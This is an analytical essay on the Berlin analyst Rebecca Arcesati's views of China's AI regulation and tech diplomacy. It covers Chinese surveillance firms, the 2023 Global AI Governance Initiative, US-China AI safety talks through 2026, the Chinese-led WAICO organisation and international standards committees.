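# Rebecca Arcesati on China's role in global AI governance and tech diplomacy

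## Who Rebecca Arcesati is and how she reads Chinese AI policy

Rebecca Arcesati analyses Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. She writes about China's laws, standards and official principles for how companies and the state may build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and about China's attempts to shape the rules other countries adopt. According to her biography at the online magazine ChinaFile, updated in June 2026, she co-heads the institute's Science, Technology and Innovation Program and works from its Brussels office. She holds a master's degree in China studies from Peking University, where she was a Yenching Scholar, and another in international studies from the University of Turin. Before joining MERICS, she helped Italian start-ups expand in China and worked as a research assistant in the China office of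 UN Women.

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in November 2013 and put 33 million euros into it over the next ten years, according to MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023). The foundation remains the largest funder and supplied 52.6 percent of its funding in 2024, when the budget was just under 4 million euros. The German government decided that year to add 500,000 euros annually. MERICS's *Transparency* page also lists the European Commission, several German ministries and two British ones among the funders of its projects. These are some of the governments Arcesati advises. MERICS states that clients and partners have no influence on its results.

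China has had MERICS under sanctions since 22 March 2021. That day, the EU sanctioned Chinese individuals and one entity over human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighurs, and China responded with sanctions on ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) accused them all of spreading "lies and disinformation", barred the individuals and their families from entering China, and restricted business with them and with institutions associated with them. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reports that by May 2025 China had lifted its sanctions on four members of the European Parliament but not those on MERICS.

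### The texts

Arcesati has set out her views on Chinese AI governance in eight texts. Most of them are short or deal mainly with something else.

- June 2021: Arcesati's *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (2021), an issue of the institute's China Monitor series. The web edition is MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.
- April 2023: an article in the magazine The Diplomat on China's draft rules for generative AI, written with her MERICS colleague Wendy Chang.
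- November 2023: a short MERICS brief, from the month of the first AI Safety Summit.
- November 2023: *AI Entanglements* (2023), by Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, a report on research and investment ties between Europe and China. The German Foreign Office paid for it.
- February 2025: a podcast, from the month of the Paris AI summit.
- December 2025: a paper on cooperation between the EU and China, in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), a compendium from the European Policy Centre in Brussels.
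- June 2026: a comment in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a written exchange among several specialists.
- 2026: Arcesati's *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology* (2026), the EU chapter of a report by a network of European think tanks.

Only the 2021 Monitor gives a general account of how China governs AI, and it came out well over a year before ChatGPT. Its cases are facial recognition, medical software and self-driving cars. Frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time) appears in these texts from 2023 on.

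### Who makes AI policy in China

Four government bodies recur in her account. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes the binding rules on algorithms and generative AI and runs a filing system through which companies submit algorithms for review. It also published the Global AI Governance Initiative, the set of international principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

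The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has relied more on principles than on binding rules. In 2019 it issued eight principles for "responsible AI", which Arcesati called the most official formulation of China's approach up to that time. It also encourages cities with AI pilot zones to apply such principles locally. MOST Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui represented China at the November 2023 summit where it signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

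The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafts white papers and technical standards. Technical standards are agreed specifications for how to build, test or manage a technology, and companies may ignore them unless a law makes them binding. In March 2023 the academy published China's first industry standard for evaluating generative AI products.

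The Foreign Ministry and other agencies speak for China abroad. The ministry, the CAC and the industry ministry jointly presented the 2023 Initiative to foreign journalists, which was unusual according to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. Foreign Ministry diplomats also led the Chinese side in the only round of talks on AI that China and the US held in 2024. A contributor to ChinaFile's exchange says one weakness of the talks was that technical experts didn't lead that delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same problem in both countries, where authority often lies with officials who don't know how to test advanced models rather than with the people who do.

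In the Monitor, Arcesati argues that Chinese AI governance grows out of dealings among central and local governments, companies, academics and the public, whose interests differ, and is not driven entirely from the top. Much of her evidence concerns who wrote the founding documents. The committee behind MOST's AI governance work had seven members, including an executive from the online retailer JD.com and one from the facial-recognition company Megvii. The earlier Beijing AI Principles came out of discussions among universities and companies under the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by MOST and the city government.

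Scholars also had their own projects. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted ethics work to focus on particular uses of AI rather than abstract rules, and he wanted public oversight of AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences based a set of principles on the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy. The government encourages such people to speak abroad because it wants more "discourse power" (huayuquan), its term for the ability to shape global debate and rules on an issue. But Arcesati thinks it is wrong to treat all their work as state messaging, because many sincerely want AI to do good and want to maintain contact with the West. These scholars often take part in Track 2 dialogues, which are international talks among people who hold no government office. Talks that also include officials are called Track 1.5.

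The public appears in her account mostly as a source of complaints, some of them effective. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called ZAO became hugely popular and almost immediately notorious for its handling of users' data. Regulators ordered its owner to take corrective action, and within months new rules required online services to label video and audio made with deep learning. The same year a citizen sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its facial-recognition entry system and won. How much the outcry influenced regulators is less clear. In the Monitor, Arcesati writes that the labelling rules came "apparently" in reaction to ZAO, while her 2023 article with Chang in The Diplomat calls them a response to the incident, without the qualifier.

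The evidence that scholars have influence is firmer. A contributor to ChinaFile's exchange recalls that the law professor Zhang Xinbao led an expert draft of a privacy law in 2019 and then helped write the law China adopted in 2021, which somewhat resembles the draft. But the debate takes place under official supervision and within the party's goals, so it is not pluralism, and Arcesati does not present it as such. The protections that citizens have won apply mainly against companies.

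### Principles and practice

By 2021 China had many AI principles but, in Arcesati's judgement, had done little to put them into effect. Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had all published ethics codes with similar language on safety, privacy and human oversight, but few firms had set up procedures to apply them. She grants that companies and governments elsewhere also fall short, but argues that the gap between principles and practice is wider in China because the Communist Party regards AI as a core means of governing and ranks state control and political security above individual rights.

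Her main example is police surveillance, above all in Xinjiang, where the Monitor says one million or more Muslims are in detention camps. Several of the companies that professed ethical AI also worked on surveillance tools. Journalists and researchers had linked Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software that identifies members of ethnic minorities, and iFlytek had supplied speech recognition that helped police monitor communications in minority languages. Arcesati insists that this goes well beyond algorithmic bias, in which a system treats a group worse because its training data are flawed or unrepresentative. Here the buyer wants the system to single out the group, and better data would help it do so.

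She covers Megvii in the most detail. In 2017 the company became a technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that Megvii had helped develop minority-recognition software, and a month later Human Rights Watch reported finding the company's facial-recognition code in an app that Xinjiang police used for mass surveillance. In July 2019 Megvii published six AI principles, a code of conduct for employees and a protocol for customers, and set up an AI Ethics Committee of executives and outside experts. The committee was supposed to advise the board based on internal investigations and whistleblower reports. The same month, the company argued that it could not prevent third parties from misusing its technology.

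In October 2019 the US put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. Megvii later opened an AI governance research institute, and in July 2020 its chief executive gave a keynote speech on ethical AI in Shanghai. Around the start of 2021 IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, produced new evidence that the company had developed technology to detect Uighur faces. One of the international experts listed as a member of Megvii's ethics committee said he had never joined, and Arcesati could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

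The case is strong, though some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Human Rights Watch later clarified that Megvii did not seem to have actively collaborated on the police app. Arcesati also relies on other people's investigations and had no inside view of the company. She doesn't mention that the principles and the committee came two or three months after the damaging press reports, which makes them look more like a response to bad publicity than a programme that surveillance work later corrupted.

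Money explains much of the companies' behaviour. The government supports AI firms through policy and is often a major customer. The surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua won police contracts in Xinjiang worth over a billion dollars between 2016 and 2018. A firm that refused such work would lose both revenue and political favour, and Arcesati doubts that private companies have much power to push back. Many did not seem to see a problem. When IPVM asked the camera maker Uniview about its Uighur-tracking software, the company pointed to its ethics code and ethics panel.

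*AI Entanglements* found a similar mixture in academic research. Arcesati and colleagues collected 36,951 English-language AI papers, published between 2017 and 2022, that had authors in both Europe and China. In 16,386 (44 percent), the Chinese side included an institution that the military controlled or had close ties to. This category is broad and includes medical and environmental work, but the report also describes specific cases, such as a 2021 study on spotting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video. A researcher at the University of Huddersfield wrote it with colleagues at a Chinese university that runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security.

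### Why the leadership sees no contradiction

Arcesati thinks China's leaders treat security and stability as the highest collective goods, ahead of privacy, transparency and individual rights, and that outsiders who call their talk of ethics simply hypocritical misread them. Under that ranking, whether an algorithm is ethical depends on whether it serves the collective. The party-state claims to be the collective's only legitimate representative, so it also decides who threatens it. Once the party has classed part of the Uighur population as a terrorist threat, it regards using AI against them as protecting everyone else. This use of AI can coexist with a real effort to keep the technology from harming the majority.

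Readers can therefore misread familiar words in Chinese AI policy. MOST's principles mention human rights, but Arcesati warns that the phrase does not imply liberal democratic values. In the same document, "societal security" means stability, and the party defines the common good.

Chinese regulators tightened the limits on what companies may collect, and several cities fined firms for violations, while the state kept nearly unrestrained power to use citizens' data for policing. This fits Arcesati's reading better than plain hypocrisy, because a government that only pretended to care about privacy would probably have set weak rules for companies too. Still, "no contradiction" is inferred from official documents and conduct, and the Monitor quotes no Chinese leader saying it.

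Her argument covers two causes of the gap between principle and practice. One was ordinary delay, because in 2021 the laws and standards were unfinished and companies disliked the cost of compliance. New regulation could narrow that part of the gap. The other cause is that the party ranks security above individual rights, which new regulation would not change and might write into law.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

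In January 2023 China began enforcing binding rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier official term for generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video). The rules required companies to label AI-generated content, file their algorithms with the CAC and obtain training data lawfully. In April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI as a whole that would require every new product to pass a security assessment before launch.

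In The Diplomat that month, Arcesati and Chang argued that the party had acted in large part to keep its internet censorship working. A chatbot can produce politically sensitive text that no censor has seen, and the authorities feared that the technology could mobilise public opinion. The draft required output to "reflect core socialist values" and banned content that subverts state power. Arcesati and Chang also linked China's speed to its political system, which let Beijing impose broad restrictions without facing a challenge. ChatGPT had meanwhile caught the drafters of the EU's AI Act off guard.

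They nevertheless thought that European lawmakers should read the draft. It made providers responsible for what their models produce, including discrimination by race, gender or religion, and required them to protect personal data, respect intellectual property and guarantee the accuracy of training data. Arcesati and Chang offered these duties as ideas to consider rather than as a template, and doubted that anyone could enforce all of them. A labelling rule would be easier to adopt than responsibility for output, because it works much the same way in a democracy. Responsibility for output is also what makes Chinese providers censor their models, so a European version would need courts and narrow definitions to hold providers responsible without leading them to censor.

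## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the AI safety summits

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, six months after the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI in China. He did so in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas investment and infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a short, non-binding list of positions on how countries should develop AI, keep it safe and govern it.

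### The text

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the Initiative the same day (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The spokesperson said that AI should serve people and human progress, and that countries should treat one another as equals and not draw "ideological lines" or form "exclusive groups" to stop others from developing it. Countries should also set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and agree on common rules that rest on broad consensus and respect each country's own policies. China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it wants other countries to help developing ones catch up.

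The spokesperson left out some of the most pointed language in the full text. In it, China calls on anyone who supplies AI abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. It says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures by single countries that raise barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain.

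Most governments could accept much of this, but the general wording covers some specific Chinese interests. The US ban on selling advanced chips to China is the obvious example of a coercive measure that disrupts the supply chain, though the text doesn't name it. Equal rights regardless of social system would protect a one-party state from exclusion, when the European Commission was presenting AI cooperation as a matter for democracies. And a government could invoke non-interference against a foreign chatbot that meddles in an election, or against one that gives Chinese users information that their censors would delete.

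The passages on safety are less detailed and don't specify who would run the tests, what would count as high risk, or what should happen to a model that fails. China pursued the proposal for a UN institution further, pressing for it at the UN in the following years.

### Bletchley and the MERICS brief

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the US and 27 other signatories adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to cooperate in studying those risks and ways to reduce them, but accepted no limits on any model.

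A week later MERICS covered both the Initiative and the summit in a news brief, *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*. The item on AI contains a quotation from Arcesati, along with an unsigned summary of the facts and an unsigned paragraph on what to watch.

The unsigned part describes the Initiative as an attempt to present China as a constructive actor on AI just as the US further restricted Chinese firms' access to chips. The timing is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because Washington published those restrictions on 17 October, the day before Xi's speech, and no government drafts and clears a set of global principles in a day. But the US had been limiting chip sales to China since October 2022, so Beijing had a year to prepare a complaint about the policy in general.

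Arcesati thought the UK had chosen "the lowest common denominator" for the summit so that countries with very different interests and values would take part. She said other governments had an interest in understanding what China was doing, since it was introducing ambitious regulation while its firms raced to release large models. She advised observers to "lower their expectations" of any agreement between China and the US on AI safety because the two countries were strategic rivals in technology.

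Her first two points are compatible. The declaration contains no specific commitments, which makes it a weak agreement, but it gave other governments an opening to ask Chinese officials how their rules work. She and Chang had recommended similar curiosity to European lawmakers that April. Her third point is advice about expectations, and it can't be tested until someone adds a date and a criterion for judging it wrong.

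### Who would follow up

The unsigned part of the brief also cites competition among Chinese agencies over AI diplomacy as a reason to doubt that concrete cooperation would follow. The Bletchley declaration committed its signatories to study frontier risks together, and much of that work consists of testing models and comparing results. In late 2023, British officials had met a vice minister from MOST, but that ministry does not audit algorithms or test and certify models. The CAC runs the filing system for algorithms and had published the Initiative, but it had not led the delegation. The first Chinese industry standard for evaluating generative AI came from an academy under a third ministry. To go further, British officials would have had to start again with agencies that had not made the commitment at Bletchley and might regard MOST as a competitor.

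MERICS gave no example of one agency blocking another, and three agencies had presented the Initiative to the foreign press together. Later events support the narrower point that China's representative keeps changing. When China and the US held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the readout that Geopolitechs (2024) published.

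The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of countries such as the UK and the US. In her chapter of di Carlo's compendium that December, Arcesati called this a "major development" that signalled China's appetite to join global discussions on AI safety and security, but she carefully described the association as "branded" as China's version of such an institute. The Paris summit's final statement, however, put more emphasis on innovation than on risk. China signed it, while the US and the UK declined.

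CnAISDA does solve the problem of whom to invite. Its leaders include Zeng Yi, the scholar who based AI principles on the idea of harmony, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. All three have spoken publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI. Technical capacity has also grown. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. But CnAISDA is an association of existing research bodies, not a regulator. It can't commit the CAC to anything or order a company to hand over a model, so a foreign government that wants a binding promise still has to find the right ministry.

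### Why governments hold back

In 2023 Arcesati gave rivalry as the reason for low expectations but did not explain how it gets in the way. She explained that in the 2025 chapter.

The US and China each want AI superior to the other's, especially for military use, which pushes both to put speed ahead of safety. Prominent people in the US industry have used the fear of falling behind, telling Washington that regulation would slow America down and so help China. Each government also has to guess at the other's intentions, and can misread them when officials treat news of a rival's progress as a threat. Arcesati thinks people pay too little attention to how China may interpret American efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In these conditions, no government will hold back without some assurance that its adversary will do the same.

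She compares this to a security dilemma, a concept the political scientist Robert Jervis explored in a 1978 article. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone ends up in more danger, even if nobody wanted conflict. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have discussed catastrophic risks in numerous Track 2 dialogues, but Arcesati finds that these exchanges rarely influence policy.

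Arcesati's account explains well why neither government limits its own laboratories. Inspectors can count missiles, but there is no agreed way to confirm that a rival has not trained a dangerous model. It explains less about measures that would not slow AI development, such as an emergency line or joint work against terrorists who want a biological weapon. Arcesati allows for these exceptions, naming the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors as one of the few subjects on which even rivals might talk. Her account therefore implies that the two countries can agree only on measures that would not slow their AI development. This is a better forecast than the advice of 2023 because events could prove it wrong.

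### US-China talks from 2024 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi met in San Francisco later in November 2023, which led to talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese protested against US "restrictions and pressure" on their AI sector. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the US to lift export controls. The talks produced no agreement.

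In November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi declared that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two rivals had reached an agreement on AI safety a year after Arcesati told observers not to expect much. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons and neither had to let the other verify compliance. No second round of talks followed Geneva during the rest of Biden's term or the first year of Donald Trump's, so Arcesati was right to call the talks "short-lived" in 2025. Geneva was still the only intergovernmental round in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

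In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. After the announcement, people in the Trump administration who had opposed restrictions on AI began to talk about guardrails. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep the models away from non-state actors, which is close to the subject Arcesati had picked out five months before.

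Arcesati contributed to a ChinaFile exchange in June 2026, and a comment there on Mythos is probably hers. The attribution rests on the comment's resemblance to her 2025 chapter, as both are concerned with Europe's late access to the model and with dangers that rivals share. The writer reports that Chinese officials had asked for access to Mythos and failed to get it, and that even the EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited only the week before. Chinese security contractors openly admitted that they had nothing comparable to counter an AI-driven attack. Some, such as 360 Security Technology, were already working on AI that finds and exploits flaws, to catch up with the American laboratories.

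Mythos thus gave Beijing reasons both to talk and to arm. The writer argues that the possible consequences "should compel Beijing and Washington to find at least some common ground" and calls the agreement to resume talks an important signal. But the writer says it "remains to be seen" whether two systems in strategic rivalry would support even basic safeguards, and regrets that citizens have little say in this while knowledge and power become concentrated in a few companies.

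The talks resumed. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then travelled to Washington, where the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".

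Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This was considerably more technical than anything that came out of Geneva. A week later, though, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In 2023 the problem had been which agency answers for China, and a similar question now applied to both countries.

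Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation with AI unless a human is involved, which extends the idea of the Lima declaration well beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the meeting, including on overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. It is unclear whether the new dialogue's session due that month took place separately from the summit. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami.

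This is more agreement than Arcesati's 2023 remark would suggest, and it fits her 2025 argument much better. Neither government has publicly promised to slow down, withhold a model or let the other inspect one. The military principle comes closest to a real limit, because both countries would be giving up an advantage that autonomous weapons could bring, but they announced no way to verify compliance.

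### The hopeful reading

Others give China's statements more weight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, argues in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Its strongest evidence is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in which he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. Fudan University (2026), a state university in Shanghai, judged after the May summit that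 the long-term prospects for cooperation with the US on AI "remain promising".

The MIRI memo is a collection of favourable quotations. It quotes the Initiative's passages on preventing risks and on a UN institution, but not its objections to exclusive groups and technology barriers. Several other entries come from scholars, including Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Arcesati has defended the sincerity of such people since 2021, but she does not think they decide policy.

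Arcesati is closer to MIRI on the Chinese leadership's own worries about AI than her caution suggests. She points out in the 2025 chapter that the party's Central Committee called in 2024 for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and that Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo session in April 2025. She thinks the party may be moving beyond its early focus on censorship to a wider set of risks. But she adds, as MIRI does not, that economic development became more important in Beijing's AI policy after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that a national drive to put AI into every sector raised Beijing's tolerance for risk.

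The disagreement is over whether a government that asks for rules would accept limits on itself. China's statements can't settle this, because the country that is behind has good reason to want rules that slow the leader. Its behaviour over chips is slightly better evidence. In 2024 China used the Geneva talks to protest against export controls, and in 2026 the Carnegie Endowment was still warning Washington against trading chips for safety commitments. Yet in September Beijing agreed to the incident channel with the controls in place, and in November, if Bessent's account is right, it accepted the military principle days after the controls were tightened. This supports the optimists, because it suggests China no longer demands relief on chips before taking modest steps on safety.

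The US, not China, openly refused wider rules that autumn. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said that the US opposed global regulation. Arcesati's argument is consistent with this because it treats both countries as caught in the same rivalry. The US position also means that nobody has yet tested China's offer by accepting it.

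## China at the United Nations and in standards bodies

China's part in intergovernmental work on AI was "still limited" when Arcesati surveyed it for MERICS in June 2021. It had stayed out of two of the best-known efforts: the AI principles that 42 countries adopted in 2019 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI, a coalition that G7 leaders initiated to promote responsible use of AI. She found this unsurprising, because both stress democratic values and human rights. She says China's government ranks political security above individual rights, so joining would mean endorsing standards that its own policing does not meet.

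Yet China did sign the G20's AI principles in June 2019, which were drawn from the OECD's, so the wording can't have been the only obstacle. China is a full member of the G20 and could negotiate the text there. It belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and would have been signing up to other countries' rules. The G20 principles are also not binding, and Arcesati noted that it was unclear whether any concrete action would follow. At UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, Chinese experts led work on the Beijing Consensus, a 2019 statement about AI in education, and contributed to the group that drafted the agency's recommendation on AI ethics.

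Arcesati treats academic exchange as part of the same effort, because the government sees it as a way to gain discourse power. One of her examples is the Berggruen China Center, which Peking University and the Berggruen Institute set up in 2018 to bring Chinese thinkers into debates on global problems. AI ethics is one of its main subjects, and it has also hosted conferences with government-affiliated think tanks that promote the leadership's vision of global governance. Tsinghua University opened an institute for AI governance in 2020 to contribute "Chinese wisdom" to the field. Its director, Xue Lan, warned that tension between China and the US was discouraging exchanges. Foreign partners of such institutes can rarely distinguish the scholars' own interests from the government's.

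### Resolutions and dialogues

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The technology magazine New Atlas reports that the US was one of them. The resolution was easy to support, since such resolutions are only recommendations and few countries would vote against help for poorer ones. But China had also chosen its subject well, because it could talk about access to AI, on which most UN members have grievances, rather than the dangers of the most capable models.

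A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released a longer programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good". The Carnegie Endowment notes that the plan also names the UN as the "main channel" for global governance and refers to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. Carnegie says China is enthusiastic about the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation.

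The UN's new AI bodies are weak evidence for such control, because they came out of the Compact and neither can make rules. The General Assembly set the terms for both in Resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence once a year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and its next session is due in New York in 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes growing distance between the United States and China at the time of the Geneva session.

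Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The UN's telecommunications agency has created its own AI commission, but DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) describes the commission's relationship to the scientific panel as unclear. China called for an international institution under the UN in 2023, but by 2026 it had founded one outside the UN, in Shanghai.

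### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

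More countries joined after the ceremony. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Brazil, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran, but none from the EU or the G7. It cites a Chinese estimate that these countries hold nearly half of the world's population. Without India, the share is nearer 40 percent. By 9 November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

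Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to train people, match members that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A Council of all members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the Council approves.

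The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so any two of those three could meet and take decisions. Magliveras warns that WAICO would in effect be a bilateral arrangement until others joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so.

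Arcesati's chapter in di Carlo's compendium came out five months after Li's proposal, but she does not mention WAICO, the Action Plan or the UN resolution in it. The MERICS brief *Europe China 360°* (2024), published two and a half weeks after the General Assembly vote, does not cover the resolution either. Other analysts have assessed WAICO, but they disagree about its purpose.

In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up only about a fifth of the General Assembly, and China found many more co-sponsors in 2024 without it. China would benefit from having a group of states agree on wording before the wider negotiation starts.

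*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, includes comments from Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. Caster argues that institutions shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and coordinating research, and that China could use WAICO in this way to make its own approach seem normal. That approach centres on cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state decides how to govern digital technology on its territory. Caster says that in practice this means deferring to state control of information.

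Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks that on present evidence WAICO mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it is a mistake to treat it mainly as a body that sets norms. Xi promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. If Chinese norms spread, she expects them to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries install than through documents. This is plausible because Chinese developers let anyone download and adapt many of their models at little cost.

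Blablová's description fits the facts better so far, since WAICO has a founding agreement and a list of promises but no standards of its own. The process she describes could still lead to the result Caster fears, because a ministry that has trained its staff on Chinese systems and built its services around them will find Chinese specifications the easiest to adopt, whatever the Council votes for.

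### How a standard gains force

Governments compete to write technical standards because voluntary standards can become requirements. A regulator may cite a standard in a rule, or a large customer may write it into contracts. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a definition that a committee adopts can enter the law of a country that had no representative at the meeting.

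Arcesati cites a 2018 white paper on AI standardisation from the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute as evidence that Beijing understands this. She thinks it reflects the government's wish to use standards to govern AI at home and abroad. In the 2025 chapter she adds that China has so far regulated AI one application at a time, and that standards may later become the basis for binding requirements. The EU, by contrast, passed one broad law and left the details for later.

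China's rules on personal data show how a voluntary standard can anticipate a law. The 2020 version of a national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification, recommended that companies obtain explicit consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. The privacy law of 2021 then generally required separate consent for sensitive data, including biometrics. Arcesati had doubted in the Monitor that anyone would enforce the earlier provision consistently, and a law at least gives a regulator grounds to fine a company.

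The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run it jointly. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which have one vote each. Experts, many of them company employees, write the drafts. The committee's subjects include terminology, risk management and how organisations should supervise their AI systems.

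Beijing hosted SC 42's first meeting in April 2018. The Monitor dates the meeting to 2019, but the article it cites appeared in June 2018. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei, while the American National Standards Institute ran the secretariat.

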